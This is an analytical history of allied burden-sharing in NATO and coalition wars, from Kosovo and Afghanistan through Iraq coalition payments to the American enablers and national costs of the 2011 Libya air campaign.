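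Senator John Warner thought the Europeans were failing to keep their side of a bargain. In a speech on 9 March 2000 (Congressional Record, 2000), he said that the United States had carried most of the air war and that the Europeans had "in return" promised to pay most of the cost of securing the peace. They had pledged billions, but the money and the international police were arriving late, and in the meantime American soldiers were acting as mayors and guarding houses. Warner had asked the administration, the United Nations and the European Union how much reconstruction money donors had given, but none of them could tell him.

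He proposed withholding half of the $2 billion that Congress was about to approve for American forces in Kosovo. The president could spend it only after certifying that the Europeans had delivered a third of their reconstruction pledges for 1999 and 2000, and three-quarters of what they had promised for humanitarian aid, police and Kosovo's budget. Without that certification by 1 June, the money could be used only to bring the troops home. Another measure in Congress set thresholds of 50 per cent for reconstruction, 85 per cent for humanitarian aid and 90 per cent for police, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Myth About America's Commitment In Kosovo*. In May, Warner and Senator Robert Byrd tried to end funding for the deployment after July 2001 unless Congress approved it again. The Senate rejected this by 53 to 47.

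Warner was right to complain about the delays. A state that fights first and relies on others to rebuild has little leverage over them once the fighting ends. The only threat he could find was to withdraw American troops, which would have put the peace at risk.

But the division of work was fairer to the United States than he suggested. No allied pilot died in combat, while peacekeepers faced riots and shootings on a mission with no end date. Peacekeeping also soon cost more than the war. Germany expected to spend $910 million on Kosovo operations in 2000, twice what it had reported for 1999 up to September. American officials expected their own peacekeeping to cost $2.04 billion in fiscal year 2000, more than the direct cost of the bombing. European analysts added that their governments had for years given eastern Europe and Russia much more aid than the United States had, and that this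 aid also made the continent safer.

The State Department eventually took a similar view. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, President George W. Bush relayed its finding that the Europeans had "carried a significant portion" of the burden of aid.

### European promises of new forces

The war embarrassed European leaders and made two existing plans more urgent. The United States had proposed the Defense Capabilities Initiative in June 1998, and NATO adopted it in April 1999, during the bombing. It listed 58 projects to make allied forces easier to move, supply and combine. The other plan came from Britain and France, who declared at Saint-Malo in December 1998 that the European Union needed "the capacity for autonomous action." In December 1999 the Union's leaders promised that by 2003 they would be able to send up to 60,000 troops to a crisis within 60 days and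 keep them there for a year.

NATO's plan would have answered the complaint about burdens by making Europeans better partners in American-led wars, while the planned European force would have let them act without the United States. American officials feared that the European force would divert scarce money to duplicate headquarters. Both plans required higher spending or a large shift within existing budgets. Peters and colleagues found that by spring 2001 few allies had made the investments NATO's plan required, and that progress on the European force was slow. The shortages remained when the allies went to war in Libya.

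### Caveats in Afghanistan

NATO took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan in 2003. The force had begun by guarding Kabul, but by late 2006 it covered the whole country. Governments that had agreed to help rebuild a fairly quiet capital were now part of a force fighting the Taliban in the south and east.

Many of them limited their risk with caveats, which restricted what their troops could do. A government that placed soldiers under a NATO commander could specify where they went, which tasks they carried out and whether they operated at night. It could also require its officers to ask the capital for permission before unusual missions. Some caveats were written down, but commanders learned of others only when an officer refused a request. Commanders had to plan around all of them. A battalion that could not leave the north, for example, was of little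 use as a reserve for the south.

Where each country's troops were stationed reinforced these limits. British, Danish and Estonian troops fought in Helmand province, Canadians in Kandahar, the Dutch in Uruzgan and Americans mainly in the east. German troops were based in the north, and the German parliament allowed them to help elsewhere only for limited periods. Italian and Spanish troops worked mainly in the west. At the Riga summit in November 2006, NATO members agreed that their forces could come to one another's aid in an emergency, but they kept many of the restrictions on ordinary operations.

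Caveats can protect civilians as well as a country's own soldiers. Weitsman describes how 14 Australian pilots called off 40 bombing missions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because they thought that the targets were not valid or that too many civilians would die. American commanders had ordered the strikes, but Australia did not punish the pilots because they were following Australian rules.

Deaths in Afghanistan show how unevenly the allies shared the risk. By the end of ISAF's mission in 2014, about 2,350 Americans, 450 Britons, 158 Canadians, 43 Danes and 50 to 60 Germans had died. That is seven to eight deaths per million people for the United States, Britain and Denmark, four to five for Canada, and less than one for Germany. Denmark had about 750 soldiers in the country at its peak and Germany about 5,000, so relative to peak troop numbers, Denmark's death rate was about five times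 Germany's.

A table of troop numbers would put Germany far ahead of Denmark, because it counts a soldier in Kunduz the same as one in Helmand. The share of national income spent on defence is no better a measure, as Deni's comparison of Greece and Denmark showed. Sandler and Murdoch found no evidence that NATO's large members bore a disproportionate share of the burden between 1990 and 1999, even when they used a broader measure of contributions to security. That period includes the Kosovo war, in which the United States flew most of the sorties. Their finding may well be right about money, but it does not measure who took the risks.

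Counting deaths has problems too. Accidents and a few bad days can distort the figures for a small contingent, and a low death toll may mean that a force kept its area quiet. The north was also safer to begin with. But the choice of region was part of the bargaining, and governments with nervous voters had good reason to ask for the safer ones.

### The cost of company in Iraq

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, it named 48 other countries as members of a "coalition of the willing." The list included Iceland and Costa Rica, which have no armies. According to GAO's *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007), 38 other countries had troops there at some point between December 2003 and May 2007. Over that period, their combined troops fell from 24,000 to 12,600, or about 8 per cent of the foreign force.

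In 1991 the allies had paid for most of the war's added cost. Now Washington was paying some of its allies' costs. By March 2007 it had spent about $1.5 billion from three funds:

| Fund | Use | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition support | Repaying partners for costs they had met themselves | 725.9 |
| Lift and sustain | Repaying the US armed services for transport, food and other help they gave partners | 702.3 |
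| Peacekeeping operations | Basic equipment, such as armour and medical supplies | 66.0 |
| Total | | 1,494.2 |

About $988 million went to support the division that Poland commanded, which included troops from 11 other countries. Georgia received $63.1 million, Ukraine $12.5 million and Mongolia $1.3 million. Jordan received $295 million, mostly for guarding its border, although GAO did not count it as a member of the coalition. Britain sent 46,000 troops to the invasion, far more than any other partner, and lost 147 soldiers by May 2007. It received $5.6 million, for improvements to an air base in Cyprus that American aircraft used.

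The Pentagon's policy was to help only countries less able to pay for themselves, so these sums look more like help with expenses than payment for joining. But the United States also gave ten countries with troops in Iraq about $525 million in military equipment, training and services between 2003 and 2006, and Jordan received another $1.34 billion. This aid was for developing their armed forces generally, so it could also serve as a reward.

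Other governments did offer money, but to Iraq itself. By April 2007, donors had promised $15.6 billion for reconstruction, about 70 per cent of it in loans. Iraq had used only $436 million of the loans and $3 billion of the grants.

### The offer to Turkey

The largest offer went to a country whose parliament turned it down. The American army wanted to send about 60,000 troops through Turkey and attack Iraq from the north. Henke, a political scientist, lists what Washington offered in her article *Buying Allies* (2019):

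- a $4 billion grant or, if Turkey preferred, a $34 billion loan at 6.25 per cent interest
- $2 billion in military aid
- $1 billion of oil from Turkey's allies in the region
- $750 million of purchases from Turkish suppliers
- $250 million for improving Turkish bases
- easier access to the American market for textiles, gold and gems

If Turkey took the grant, the package was worth $8 billion before the trade benefits. The loan could have been worth more, because Turkey would otherwise have paid about twice the interest. Borrowing the full $34 billion would have saved it about $2.1 billion a year, so the saving would have exceeded the grant after two years.

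On 1 March 2003, 264 members of the Turkish parliament voted for the deployment, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. The motion needed a majority of those present and fell three votes short. Most Turks opposed the war, and many feared that it would lead to a Kurdish state on their border. Compensating the government for economic losses could not protect members of parliament from their voters. Public haggling over the price may have made a yes vote harder by letting opponents say that Turkey was selling its territory.

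In 1991 a comparable American offer helped keep Turkey in the coalition. Henke puts it at $8.3 billion in direct aid and $8 billion in military equipment, along with free oil from the Gulf states. In 2003 the United States had a weaker legal case than in 1991 and needed Turkey for a ground invasion.

After the vote, Washington and Ankara negotiated a smaller role for Turkey in return for $8.5 billion in loans. The loans were to come in four instalments, and Turkey could have converted the last two into a grant. The American division meant for the northern front sailed to Kuwait instead and arrived too late for the start of the invasion.

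### How leaders buy partners

Henke argues that such payments are normal. She examined seven operations, from the Korean War to the African Union's mission in Somalia, using archives, interviews and published sources. In each case a "pivotal state" cared most about the operation, recruited others and provided most of the money to reward them.

She distinguishes two forms of payment. Deployment subsidies cover the costs of the mission itself, such as transport, equipment, training and insurance. Political side deals are unrelated to those costs and include debt relief (as Egypt received in 1990), trade concessions and the lifting of sanctions. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a government may use general aid to pay for its deployment and the coalition leader seldom checks.

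Some recipients want to join but cannot afford to. Colombia's president was keen to fight communism in Korea, but he sent ground troops only after Washington agreed to pay for transport and supplies. Others, like Turkey in 2003, have something the coalition leader badly needs. A third group sees a chance to bargain. In 1951 South Africa threatened to leave the Korean War unless it could buy American jets, and it got them for $5,447 each instead of the usual $58,000.

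Both sides have reasons to hide these arrangements. The leader wants its coalition to look like genuine international support, and the partner does not want its soldiers to look like mercenaries. During the Vietnam War the United States insisted on secrecy. South Korea's president told the public that his troops were repaying American help in the Korean War, while Washington provided about $1 billion in pay and allowances between 1965 and 1970. Some deals consist only of an unspecified promise of future support. Bulgaria had lobbied for years for the United States to recognise it as a market economy, and the Commerce Department did so on 28 February 2003, three weeks before the invasion of Iraq. The timing suggests a bargain but does not prove one. Henke acknowledges that her conclusions about recent wars are more tentative because governments have released fewer documents.

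Paying allies to send troops can be cheap. An American soldier in Vietnam cost about $13,000 a year, while the subsidy for a South Korean soldier was between $5,000 and $7,800. In 2004 the Polish politician Radoslaw Sikorski claimed that Poland's troops were saving the United States $900 million a year in Iraq. He divided the monthly cost of the occupation by the number of American soldiers, which gave $30,000 each, and multiplied this by Poland's 2,500 troops. His estimate assumes that Washington would otherwise have sent another 2,500 Americans. It also uses the average cost of a soldier, which includes expenses that a few extra troops would hardly have changed.

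Political concessions are harder to measure. A lead state that asks dozens of governments for troops reveals how much it wants them, so weaker states can ask for a lot in return. South Korea made its contribution to Iraq conditional on a change in the American position on North Korea's nuclear programme, and largely got the change it wanted.

Subsidised troops may also fight less hard. Henke describes the concern that a government may use caveats to keep its costs below what it receives. This is plausible for some small contingents, but it cannot explain Germany's caveats, the best known in Afghanistan, because Germany was not there for American money. Georgia is a counterexample, because the United States trained and equipped its troops and they later fought in Helmand without caveats.

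### Money or security

The usual explanation is that states join coalitions because they share a threat, belong to the same alliance or hold similar values. This fits many of the countries in the Iraq coalition better than payment does. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were each offered $3 million in military aid in 2003, a trivial sum for joining a controversial war. All three were about to enter NATO and depended on American protection against Russia. Australia and New Zealand had fought in Vietnam without asking for money, although others in the same coalition charged for it.

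Poland shows how hard it is to separate the desire for rewards from security interests. American money enabled Poland to run a division, but covering a country's expenses does not give it a reason to go. Polish leaders also hoped for a missile shield, which is both a reward and a security interest, and a leaked embassy memo from July 2004 listed requests for scholarships, help with transport planes and visa-free travel. Henke counts Australia as opportunistic in Korea because it wanted a defence agreement with the United States, but if a promise of protection counts as payment, almost every small ally is paid.

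Subsidies let poor but willing states take part, and large side deals can persuade a state to join when it would otherwise have stayed out, if its voters will tolerate the war. Both are much less reliable for keeping partners in a coalition. In April 2004 Spain's new government announced that it would withdraw its 1,300 soldiers from Iraq. Honduras and the Dominican Republic soon followed, even though they were receiving American military aid.

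## What the United States supplied in the 2011 Libya campaign

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled for more than four decades. By mid-March his army was approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupying force. The air campaign that followed lasted until 31 October, eleven days after Qaddafi's death. The United States had flown about half of the bombing missions and most of the support flights over Kosovo. In Libya it soon left most of the bombing to others but kept supplying enablers, the supporting capabilities that strike aircraft need, such as aerial refuelling and surveillance.

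### From American to NATO command

France attacked first, as Mueller (2015) recounts in the RAND study *Precision and Purpose*. On 19 March about 20 French aircraft flew some 1,500 kilometres and destroyed four armoured vehicles outside Benghazi. Within hours American and British vessels launched more than a hundred cruise missiles at air defences along the Libyan coast. For the next twelve days the US Africa Command led a coalition that grew to twelve countries, although at first the French, British and American operations only ran in parallel. The coalition established a no-fly zone within 72 hours and stopped the advance on Benghazi.

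President Barack Obama said early on that after about a week the United States would provide only the support its allies could not do without. NATO took over the arms embargo on 23 March, the no-fly zone on 25 March and the protection of civilians on 31 March. A few days later the United States withdrew most of its strike aircraft and kept them on standby. Charles Bouchard, a Canadian general, now commanded the whole operation, and Ralph Jodice, an American general, ran the air campaign.

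Fourteen of NATO's 28 members took part at the start of this second phase, along with Sweden, Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Only six of the members were attacking ground targets: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France and Norway. Italy joined them later. The Netherlands sent F-16s with orders not to bomb, and Germany, which had abstained in the Security Council, sent no aircraft.

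The rebels made little progress until May, when they pushed Qaddafi's troops out of the centre of Misrata. They took Tripoli in August and Sirte, the last big stronghold, on 20 October.

### How many sorties

NATO's *Operation UNIFIED PROTECTOR Final Mission Stats* (2011) reports over 26,500 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), of which over 9,700 were strike sorties, and over 5,900 military targets destroyed. Strike sorties were meant to find and attack targets, but many crews returned without dropping their bombs.

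Other NATO totals are slightly lower because they are earlier or rounded. NATO (2011) counted 26,156 sorties and 9,634 strike sorties by 20 October. *We answered the call*, NATO's announcement of the operation's end, gives about 26,000 sorties and more than 9,600 strike sorties.

All these counts leave out the opening phase. Africa Command recorded 1,990 sorties in that period, including 952 strike sorties, which brings the campaign total to about 28,500 sorties, including about 10,650 strike sorties. But the US Air Force counted 2,132 sorties by its own aircraft in the opening phase, more than Africa Command's figure for the entire coalition. The Air Force probably included transport and other support flights that Africa Command did not.

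### A Belgian strike from start to finish

Belgium based six F-16s at Araxos in western Greece, about 500 nautical miles from Tripoli. Suppose one of them was going to bomb a munitions depot that planners had chosen in advance.

The coalition needed surveillance aircraft to find targets. Most of those that could watch large areas for hours were American, including U-2s, Global Hawk drones and a Joint STARS radar aircraft. Britain sent two Sentinel radar aircraft, and France had reconnaissance fighters. Swedish Gripens flew a third of all tactical reconnaissance during the second half of their deployment.

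To prepare a target from the pictures, analysts then had to work out what the building was for and exactly where it stood, and estimate the likely damage to anything nearby. *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector* (Phinney 2014) explains that few countries can do all of this themselves. Most of the people who could were American, and at first the United States could not give NATO many of the target folders they had prepared, because the folders contained classified images.

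Bouchard then decided which targets went on NATO's priority list, and a Belgian officer in Italy, with a legal adviser, checked that Belgium was willing to attack this target. Each country had such a "red-card holder." In April NATO let these officers see targets still in development so they could object early. Unlike a veto in the Kosovo war, a red card kept only that country's aircraft out of an attack. Once the target was approved, planners added the attack to the day's flying plan, which took 72 hours to produce and carry out.

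The cruise missiles had already destroyed much of Libya's air defence, but mobile launchers remained. Six American F-16CJs, a similar number of US Navy jamming aircraft and Italian Tornados dealt with these. There were too few of these aircraft to escort every mission, so they gave priority to the most dangerous ones. Danish F-16s usually flew without an escort, and Belgian F-16s could not count on one.

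Belgian pilots refuelled from a tanker off the coast on the way to Libya, and often from another on the way back. American tankers flew from Morón in southern Spain and Istres in southern France, took more than two hours to arrive, and then circled for five or six hours. Belgium also used French tankers and, until 4 April, a Dutch one. Turkish tankers were flying nearby, but Turkey allowed them to refuel only Turkish aircraft. On 7 October Belgium cancelled two missions because no tanker was available.

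AWACS radar aircraft directed air traffic during the campaign. NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011) describes how their crews passed orders to fighters and other aircraft in flight. NATO members jointly own a fleet of these aircraft, and American crews filled only one of the four slots needed to keep an AWACS over the area day and night.

Belgium supplied the pilot, the F-16, the camera pod under it and the bomb, but it still depended partly on the United States. Of the 473 bombs that Belgian pilots dropped in the campaign, 331 were guided by GPS, the satellite network that the US military runs.

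After the strike, someone had to check whether the depot had been destroyed. The pilot's video and report were often the best evidence. NATO's headquarters was so short of people and equipment that it struggled to go beyond an initial damage assessment.

About 30 per cent of Belgian missions had planned targets. In 65 per cent, the crews patrolled an area looking for something to attack and had to get approval in flight. American Predator drones were especially useful on these patrols because they could circle for hours and point a laser at a target to guide another country's bomb.

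### The American share by function

By Africa Command's count, American aircraft flew 1,206 of the coalition's 1,990 sorties in the opening phase, or 61 per cent, and 463 of the 952 strike sorties, or 49 per cent. One chapter of Mueller's book says the United States flew the "vast majority" of strike sorties in this phase, but Africa Command's figures do not support that. The US Navy did fire nearly all the cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines in the first ten days, 192 of 199.

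Under NATO command the American share fell to 27 per cent of all sorties. Most of these 7,100 or so flights were in support of other aircraft:

| Function | American sorties | American aircraft | Other countries' aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | over 4,200 | 19 tankers | about 13 tankers |
| Suppressing air defences and jamming | over 1,500 | 6 F-16CJs and about 5 jamming aircraft | 7 Italian Tornados |
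| Drones | about 450 | Predators and Global Hawks | 1 French Harfang, from August |
| Other reconnaissance | about 200 | U-2, Joint STARS, Rivet Joint and others | British, French, Swedish and other aircraft |
| Ground attack | about 100 | | most of the strike force |

The United States supplied roughly 60 per cent of the tankers and of the aircraft for suppressing air defences, and nearly all the drones. Its share of the refuelling was probably larger than its share of the tankers. France flew 580 refuelling sorties in the two phases together, while the United States flew more than 4,500.

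The Pentagon told reporters in August that American aircraft had flown 1,210 strike sorties under NATO and dropped weapons on 262 of them. The number of ground-attack sorties is doubtful because the Pentagon may have counted flights against air defences as strikes. It also reported 101 Predator strikes. Obama had approved armed Predators in April, when Qaddafi's troops in Misrata were disguising themselves as civilians and fast-jet pilots struggled to tell them from real civilians.

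### The missing targeting staff

NATO planned to run the air campaign from two places, with the commander, Jodice, and most of his intelligence staff at Izmir in Turkey and the operations centre at Poggio Renatico in northern Italy. The centre had about 94 people, who normally policed NATO's own airspace. According to Phinney, Jodice gave up on this arrangement almost at once and flew to Italy on 1 April. His staff calculated that they needed about 400 people, but they never received more than three-quarters of those they asked for.

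Specialists in intelligence and targeting were the hardest to find. When the United States reduced its role, it withheld much of its intelligence and did not immediately send trained staff to replace the people who had run the opening phase. The American colonel in charge of NATO's intelligence division described the consequences in a blunt email that spread through the Pentagon, and more help followed.

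Accounts differ on how long the shortage lasted. A senior American official told one of Mueller's contributors that Jodice had everything he needed by the beginning of May, but Phinney writes that NATO could not strike quickly and effectively until mid-June. Either way, NATO fought for at least a month without a proper targeting staff, while its governments wanted no civilian casualties at all. An extra squadron of European fighters would have done little to fix the shortage.

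Secrecy made the problem worse. Danish officers complained afterwards that the United States and Britain shared intelligence with each other but not with the rest of the coalition, including countries flying some of the hardest missions.

### Who dropped the bombs

France says that it flew 25 per cent of the coalition's sorties and 35 per cent of the offensive ones. Its own totals, nearly 5,600 sorties and 3,100 offensive sorties, are about 20 and 29 per cent of the respective totals for the whole campaign. French officials may have used a narrower count of the coalition's sorties. By either measure, France was one of the two largest contributors of strikes, and it carried out nearly 90 per cent of the helicopter attacks.

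The smaller air forces can be compared more easily, since four of them each sent six F-16s:

| Country | Sorties | Guided bombs dropped | Approximate share of all strike sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,288 | 923 | 12% |
| Norway | 615 | 588 | 6% |
| Belgium | 620 | 473 | 6% |
| Netherlands | 591 | 0 | 0% |

Britain had dropped about 1,400 guided weapons by 24 October. It had sent 16 Tornados and eight Typhoons to Italy, four times as many aircraft as Denmark sent. Denmark kept two of its six aircraft in reserve and flew each of the other four twice a day for most of the campaign.

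Canada sent seven CF-18s and bombed from the beginning of NATO's operation. Italian aircraft at first only suppressed air defences. Italy also provided most of the nearby bases, which sortie counts don't include. Canada, Italy, Britain, Qatar and the Emirates flew most of the remaining strike sorties, between a third and two-fifths of the total.

Norway left the campaign early. In June its government announced that it would withdraw its fighters by 1 August because an air force of its size could not keep up the effort. France brought its aircraft carrier home in August, while Denmark and Belgium stayed to the end.

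The Dutch F-16s dropped no bombs but were useful for reconnaissance. Their pilots used camera pods to watch the front lines and send back what they saw. Jodice later said he was so short of reconnaissance that the aircraft were worth more to him in this role than they would have been as bombers.

### The munitions shortage

In mid-April, two weeks into NATO's operation, the press reported that the alliance might be running out of guided bombs. Some of the small air forces were using theirs quickly. Norway had dropped 266 by 1 May, almost half of its eventual total.

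Denmark came closest to running out of bombs. It borrowed weapons from other governments, obtained bomb bodies and fuzes from Dutch stocks, and bought more fuzes from an Israeli company. It also ordered new guided bombs, but they arrived when the war was nearly over and no targets remained. Belgium ran short of bombs with hardened cases, which can break through concrete, and sometimes had to use ordinary ones.

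Danish and Belgian officers blamed their trouble with bomb supplies on small stocks, the time it took to get new bombs, and the lack of any country in charge of resupply. Each government had to make its own arrangements during the war. Differences between weapons also limited who could lend to whom. French Rafales, for example, dropped a French bomb with a rocket motor that a Danish F-16 could not use. But these differences explain little of the trouble in Denmark and Belgium, which flew the same type of aircraft as the Dutch and the Norwegians and used many of the same American-designed bombs.

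No Danish mission had to stop for lack of bombs. Mueller's account suggests that the shortage caused anxiety and the use of some weapons poorly suited to their targets, but limited the campaign much less than the shortages of tankers and targeting staff did.

### Could the allies have managed alone?

Even with American help, the campaign was slow. NATO flew an average of about 45 strike sorties a day, and never quite reached 70, in a country about the size of Alaska. It flew 26,500 sorties in total over seven months, or roughly 120 a day, compared with nearly 490 a day over Kosovo.

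Richard Evans, the officer who managed the tankers, thought their number was the main limit on the operation. Other American officials, as well as Phinney and Mueller, put more weight on surveillance and targeting. Both could be right, because tankers determined how many aircraft could wait over Libya, and targeting staff determined how many targets those aircraft had. The Norwegian and Belgian figures fit the second explanation at least in part, because pilots from both countries averaged less than one bomb per sortie, although an F-16 can carry several.

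There is good evidence that the allies could have carried out some air operations without the United States. The first French raid used six French tankers and a French radar aircraft, and nobody had attacked the air defences beforehand. A Libyan missile crew spotted the aircraft, which were out of range. Danish F-16s flew from Sigonella in Sicily, only 300 nautical miles from Tripoli, and could complete some missions without refuelling. Mueller also thinks that planners overestimated the Libyan air defences, and that firing so many cruise missiles at them was probably poor value for money. The suppression of air defences was therefore probably the easiest of the main American contributions to do without, provided that governments would accept the risk of losing pilots. After the war the French pointed to their first raid to play down their reliance on American help against air defences. Camille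 Grand, who wrote the French chapter of Mueller's book, doubts that such a risky approach would have worked for a whole campaign, because France was probably not ready to lose many aircraft.

Refuelling was harder to replace. Without the American tankers, the allies would have had about 13 of the 32. If strike sorties had fallen in proportion, NATO would have flown about 18 a day. This is a crude estimate, since tankers differ in size and the allies could have saved fuel by moving fighters closer to Libya. But when Belgium and Norway looked at sharing Souda in Crete, they concluded that there was not enough room. The Americans also searched the Mediterranean for better tanker bases and found none with all three things they needed: a long enough runway, enough fuel and enough parking space.

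Mueller concludes that without the United States, the other members could not have carried out the operation as it was, but could have managed a smaller, less precise one that would probably have cost them considerably more. Whether that would have been enough for the rebels to win is uncertain. He also points out that some of the participating countries would not have joined if the United States had not been involved.

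Although a weak European campaign might have worn Qaddafi down over a year or two, in March Benghazi could have fallen within days. The French raid helped stop the leading troops, but it took the much larger American-led effort of the following week to drive the army back.

### What hold this gave Washington

Because the United States owned most of the tankers, it could in principle have ended its partners' war by withdrawing them, but there is little sign that it ever threatened to do so. The clearest threat to withdraw support came from Italy. When France was resisting NATO command in March, Italy reportedly said it would stop supporting coalition aircraft at its bases and close its airspace unless NATO took charge. Washington and London also wanted NATO command, and France gave in.

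After that, the United States had modest influence over how the war was fought. By the summer, France and Britain wanted to hit Qaddafi harder. American officials preferred to wait because they expected his forces to crumble and feared that a mistake would split the alliance. The two European governments sent attack helicopters anyway, and then trainers and equipment for the rebels. Britain also argued for a longer list of targets.

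The allies could not speed up the air campaign much without more American support. Jodice kept asking for additional forces, knowing that he would not get them. Washington in effect limited the pace by deciding how many tankers, drones and analysts to provide, which suited its preference for patience. This may not have been deliberate, since the US Air Force was also supporting the war in Afghanistan and was short of the same people and aircraft.

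The dependence also exposed the allies to American domestic politics. Congress never authorised the operation or voted money for it, and on 24 June the House of Representatives voted down a resolution to authorise it. Without authorisation or funding, the Air Force had no power to call up reservists for the tankers, so it relied on volunteers and paid them out of training funds. By mid-July it was running out of volunteers, so it moved regular crews from the Middle East to Spain and called up reservists to replace them in the Middle East, which it was allowed to do. The tankers kept flying, but European governments had no say in the House vote or in how the Air Force found crews.

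Withdrawing the tankers would have hurt Washington too. Obama had publicly called for Qaddafi to go, and a collapse of the campaign would have been as much an American failure as a European one. A threat to withdraw them would therefore have been hard to believe, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory suggests. Washington had the most leverage in March, before it committed itself. It insisted then on a broad mandate and an early handover, and it got both.

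### European capacity since 2011

European governments have since done more to improve refuelling than surveillance. The Netherlands and Luxembourg started a shared fleet of Airbus A330 tankers, which received its first aircraft in 2020. Other countries bought into it, and the number on order or in service rose to twelve when Denmark and Sweden joined in 2025. France planned to replace its old tankers with fifteen of the same aircraft, and Britain has up to fourteen. Once all have arrived, the three fleets will have about 40 modern tankers, compared with the 13 or so that America's partners sent to Libya. However, the Kosovo war showed that governments do not send every tanker they own.

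NATO bought five large surveillance drones, a version of the American Global Hawk, and based them at Sigonella. The last arrived in 2020. They allow the alliance to watch a wide area without borrowing American drones, although an American company makes them. Other capabilities have shrunk. In 2021 Britain retired its Sentinel and AWACS surveillance aircraft, which had flown over Libya, before a replacement for the AWACS was ready. NATO's own AWACS are old. In November 2025 the Dutch government announced that the alliance had dropped its plan to replace them with six Boeing E-7s after the United States pulled out of the purchase.

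## The dispute over who paid and who fought in Libya

In Libya, as over Kosovo, each government paid for its own aircraft, ships, fuel and bombs, under NATO's principle that "costs lie where they fall". According to a NATO official quoted in Rettig's *End of NATO’s Libya Intervention Means Financial Relief for Allies*, common funds paid for the alliance's AWACS radar aircraft, at about €5.4 million a month, and for headquarters and staff, at about €5.6 million in all. This common funding came to roughly $60 million over seven months.

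### What each government spent

The official figures below are incremental costs. The dollar amounts and the last two columns are approximate.

| Country | Extra cost | In millions of US dollars | Dollars per head | Share of 2011 defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (to September) | $1.1 billion | 1,100 | 3.50 | 0.15% |
| France | €368.5 million | 510 | 7.80 | 1% |
| United Kingdom | £212 million | 340 | 5.40 | 0.5% |
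| Canada | about C$100 million | 100 | 2.90 | 0.5% |

CBS News' *Libya mission cost U.S. more than $1 billion* notes that the American figure covers only Pentagon spending and leaves out the State Department and the CIA. An earlier version, $896 million through the end of July, included military operations and non-lethal aid to the rebels, according to *Cost of U.S. Libya Ops About 3 Days in Afghanistan* (2011). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does Libya Cost United States* says it was unclear whether the Pentagon had counted an F-15, worth about $30 million, that crashed in March. It also lists $84 million in American humanitarian aid. *U.S. spends $2 billion total on Libya operations* (2011) reports both the Pentagon's figure and Vice President Joe Biden's statement, after Qaddafi's death, that the United States had spent $2 billion in total. Biden may have been including other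 agencies.

Britain's figure consists of £145 million in operating costs and £67 million to replace munitions. Hammond (2011), in *Thursday 8th December 2011*, told Parliament that the defence ministry had in October predicted a higher total of £300 million, including £140 million for munitions. He attributed the drop to the quick end of the operation and a review of what new munitions would cost.

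France spent €120 million on equipment maintenance, €100.9 million on munitions, €58.4 million on allowances for deployed personnel, €55 million on fuel and €34.2 million on other expenses, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Munitions made up 27 per cent of the total. A budget report by the Sénat, the upper house, says they usually account for only 2.5 per cent of the cost of French operations abroad.

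Canada's defence department later put the full cost of its mission at C$347 million, more than three times the extra cost. The difference is mostly what Canada would have spent on the same people and aircraft at home.

Per head, the United States paid less than Britain and less than half as much as France. Even Biden's figure of $2 billion is only $6.40 per American. The countries whose small air forces bombed heavily probably paid the most per head. France's extra cost was about €66,000 per sortie. At that rate, Denmark's 1,288 sorties would have cost $21 per Dane, and Norway's 615 about $11 per Norwegian. These are rough estimates, partly because the French rate includes the cost of an aircraft carrier.

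The United States charged its allies for some of its support. AIN's *NATO Airpower Costly But Effective Over Libya* reported that by late August the United States had sold them weapons, fuel and technical help worth $220 million.

### Which budget the money came from

Defence ministries cared about where the money came from as well as how much they spent. Congress had voted no money for Libya, so the Pentagon had to pay from its existing budget. "We're fundamentally having to eat that one," Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, said in May, according to Inside Defense. In Britain, by contrast, the Treasury paid from its reserve, on top of the defence budget.

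French law also provided that a reserve shared by all ministries would pay for unexpected operations, but it did not specify how much of that reserve would come from ministries other than defence. In 2008 civilian ministries had supplied only 20 per cent of the cuts that paid for operations abroad. When the Senate's budget rapporteurs asked about Libya, the government replied that the money would come from outside the defence equipment budget, in a way it had yet to define, an answer the rapporteurs called an elegant understatement.

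In September 2011 a British member of parliament, Philip Hollobone, asked Prime Minister David Cameron whether Libya itself should contribute to the cost, since it had oil and governments were about to unfreeze about $15 billion of its assets. Cameron called this "an entirely reasonable point" but said that Britain had not discussed it with the Libyans, according to Parallel Parliament's *Libya Debate* (2011). The UN had required Iraq to compensate the victims of its invasion but not the armies that reversed it, so charging Libya for the campaign would have gone further. It would also have made the people the campaign was meant to protect pay for it.

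### Gates's speech in Brussels

On 10 June 2011, less than three months into the campaign, Gates gave his last policy speech as defence secretary. In *Reflections on the status and future of the transatlantic alliance* (Gates, 2011), he complained that every NATO member had voted for the Libya mission, but fewer than half had taken part and fewer than a third were willing to strike. These proportions are about right, since around half of the 28 members participated and eight, including the United States and Italy, attacked ground targets at some point.

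Gates said that some allies lacked the will to fight, but that many stayed on the sidelines "simply because they can't," especially because they lacked surveillance aircraft and people trained to find targets. He said NATO's air operations centre was designed to handle more than 300 sorties a day but was struggling to launch about 150. Lack of money was part of the problem. By one estimate, European defence spending had fallen by nearly 15 per cent in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only five NATO members spent more than 2 per cent of GDP on defence. Yet the non-American members together still spent over $300 billion a year, which Gates thought could buy far more usable forces if they spent it better.

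Gates's examples of allies who did well were small countries. He said Norway and Denmark had supplied 12 per cent of the strike aircraft and hit about a third of the targets. Over the whole campaign, they flew about 18 per cent of the strike sorties. Gates's one-third figure may still have been accurate in June, before Norway withdrew, and it counted targets rather than sorties. By either measure, the two countries did more than their share of the aircraft suggested. As in Afghanistan, the 2 per cent spending target was a poor guide to who would fight, since neither country met it, while Greece met it and did not bomb.

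Gates warned that American politicians who had not grown up with the Cold War might decide that NATO was not worth the cost. The American share of the alliance's defence spending had risen from roughly half during the Cold War to more than 75 per cent. He said NATO faced "a dim, if not dismal future" if this continued. China Daily's *Gates* (2011), an agency report, said that some allies bristled at the speech but Britain quickly agreed with it.

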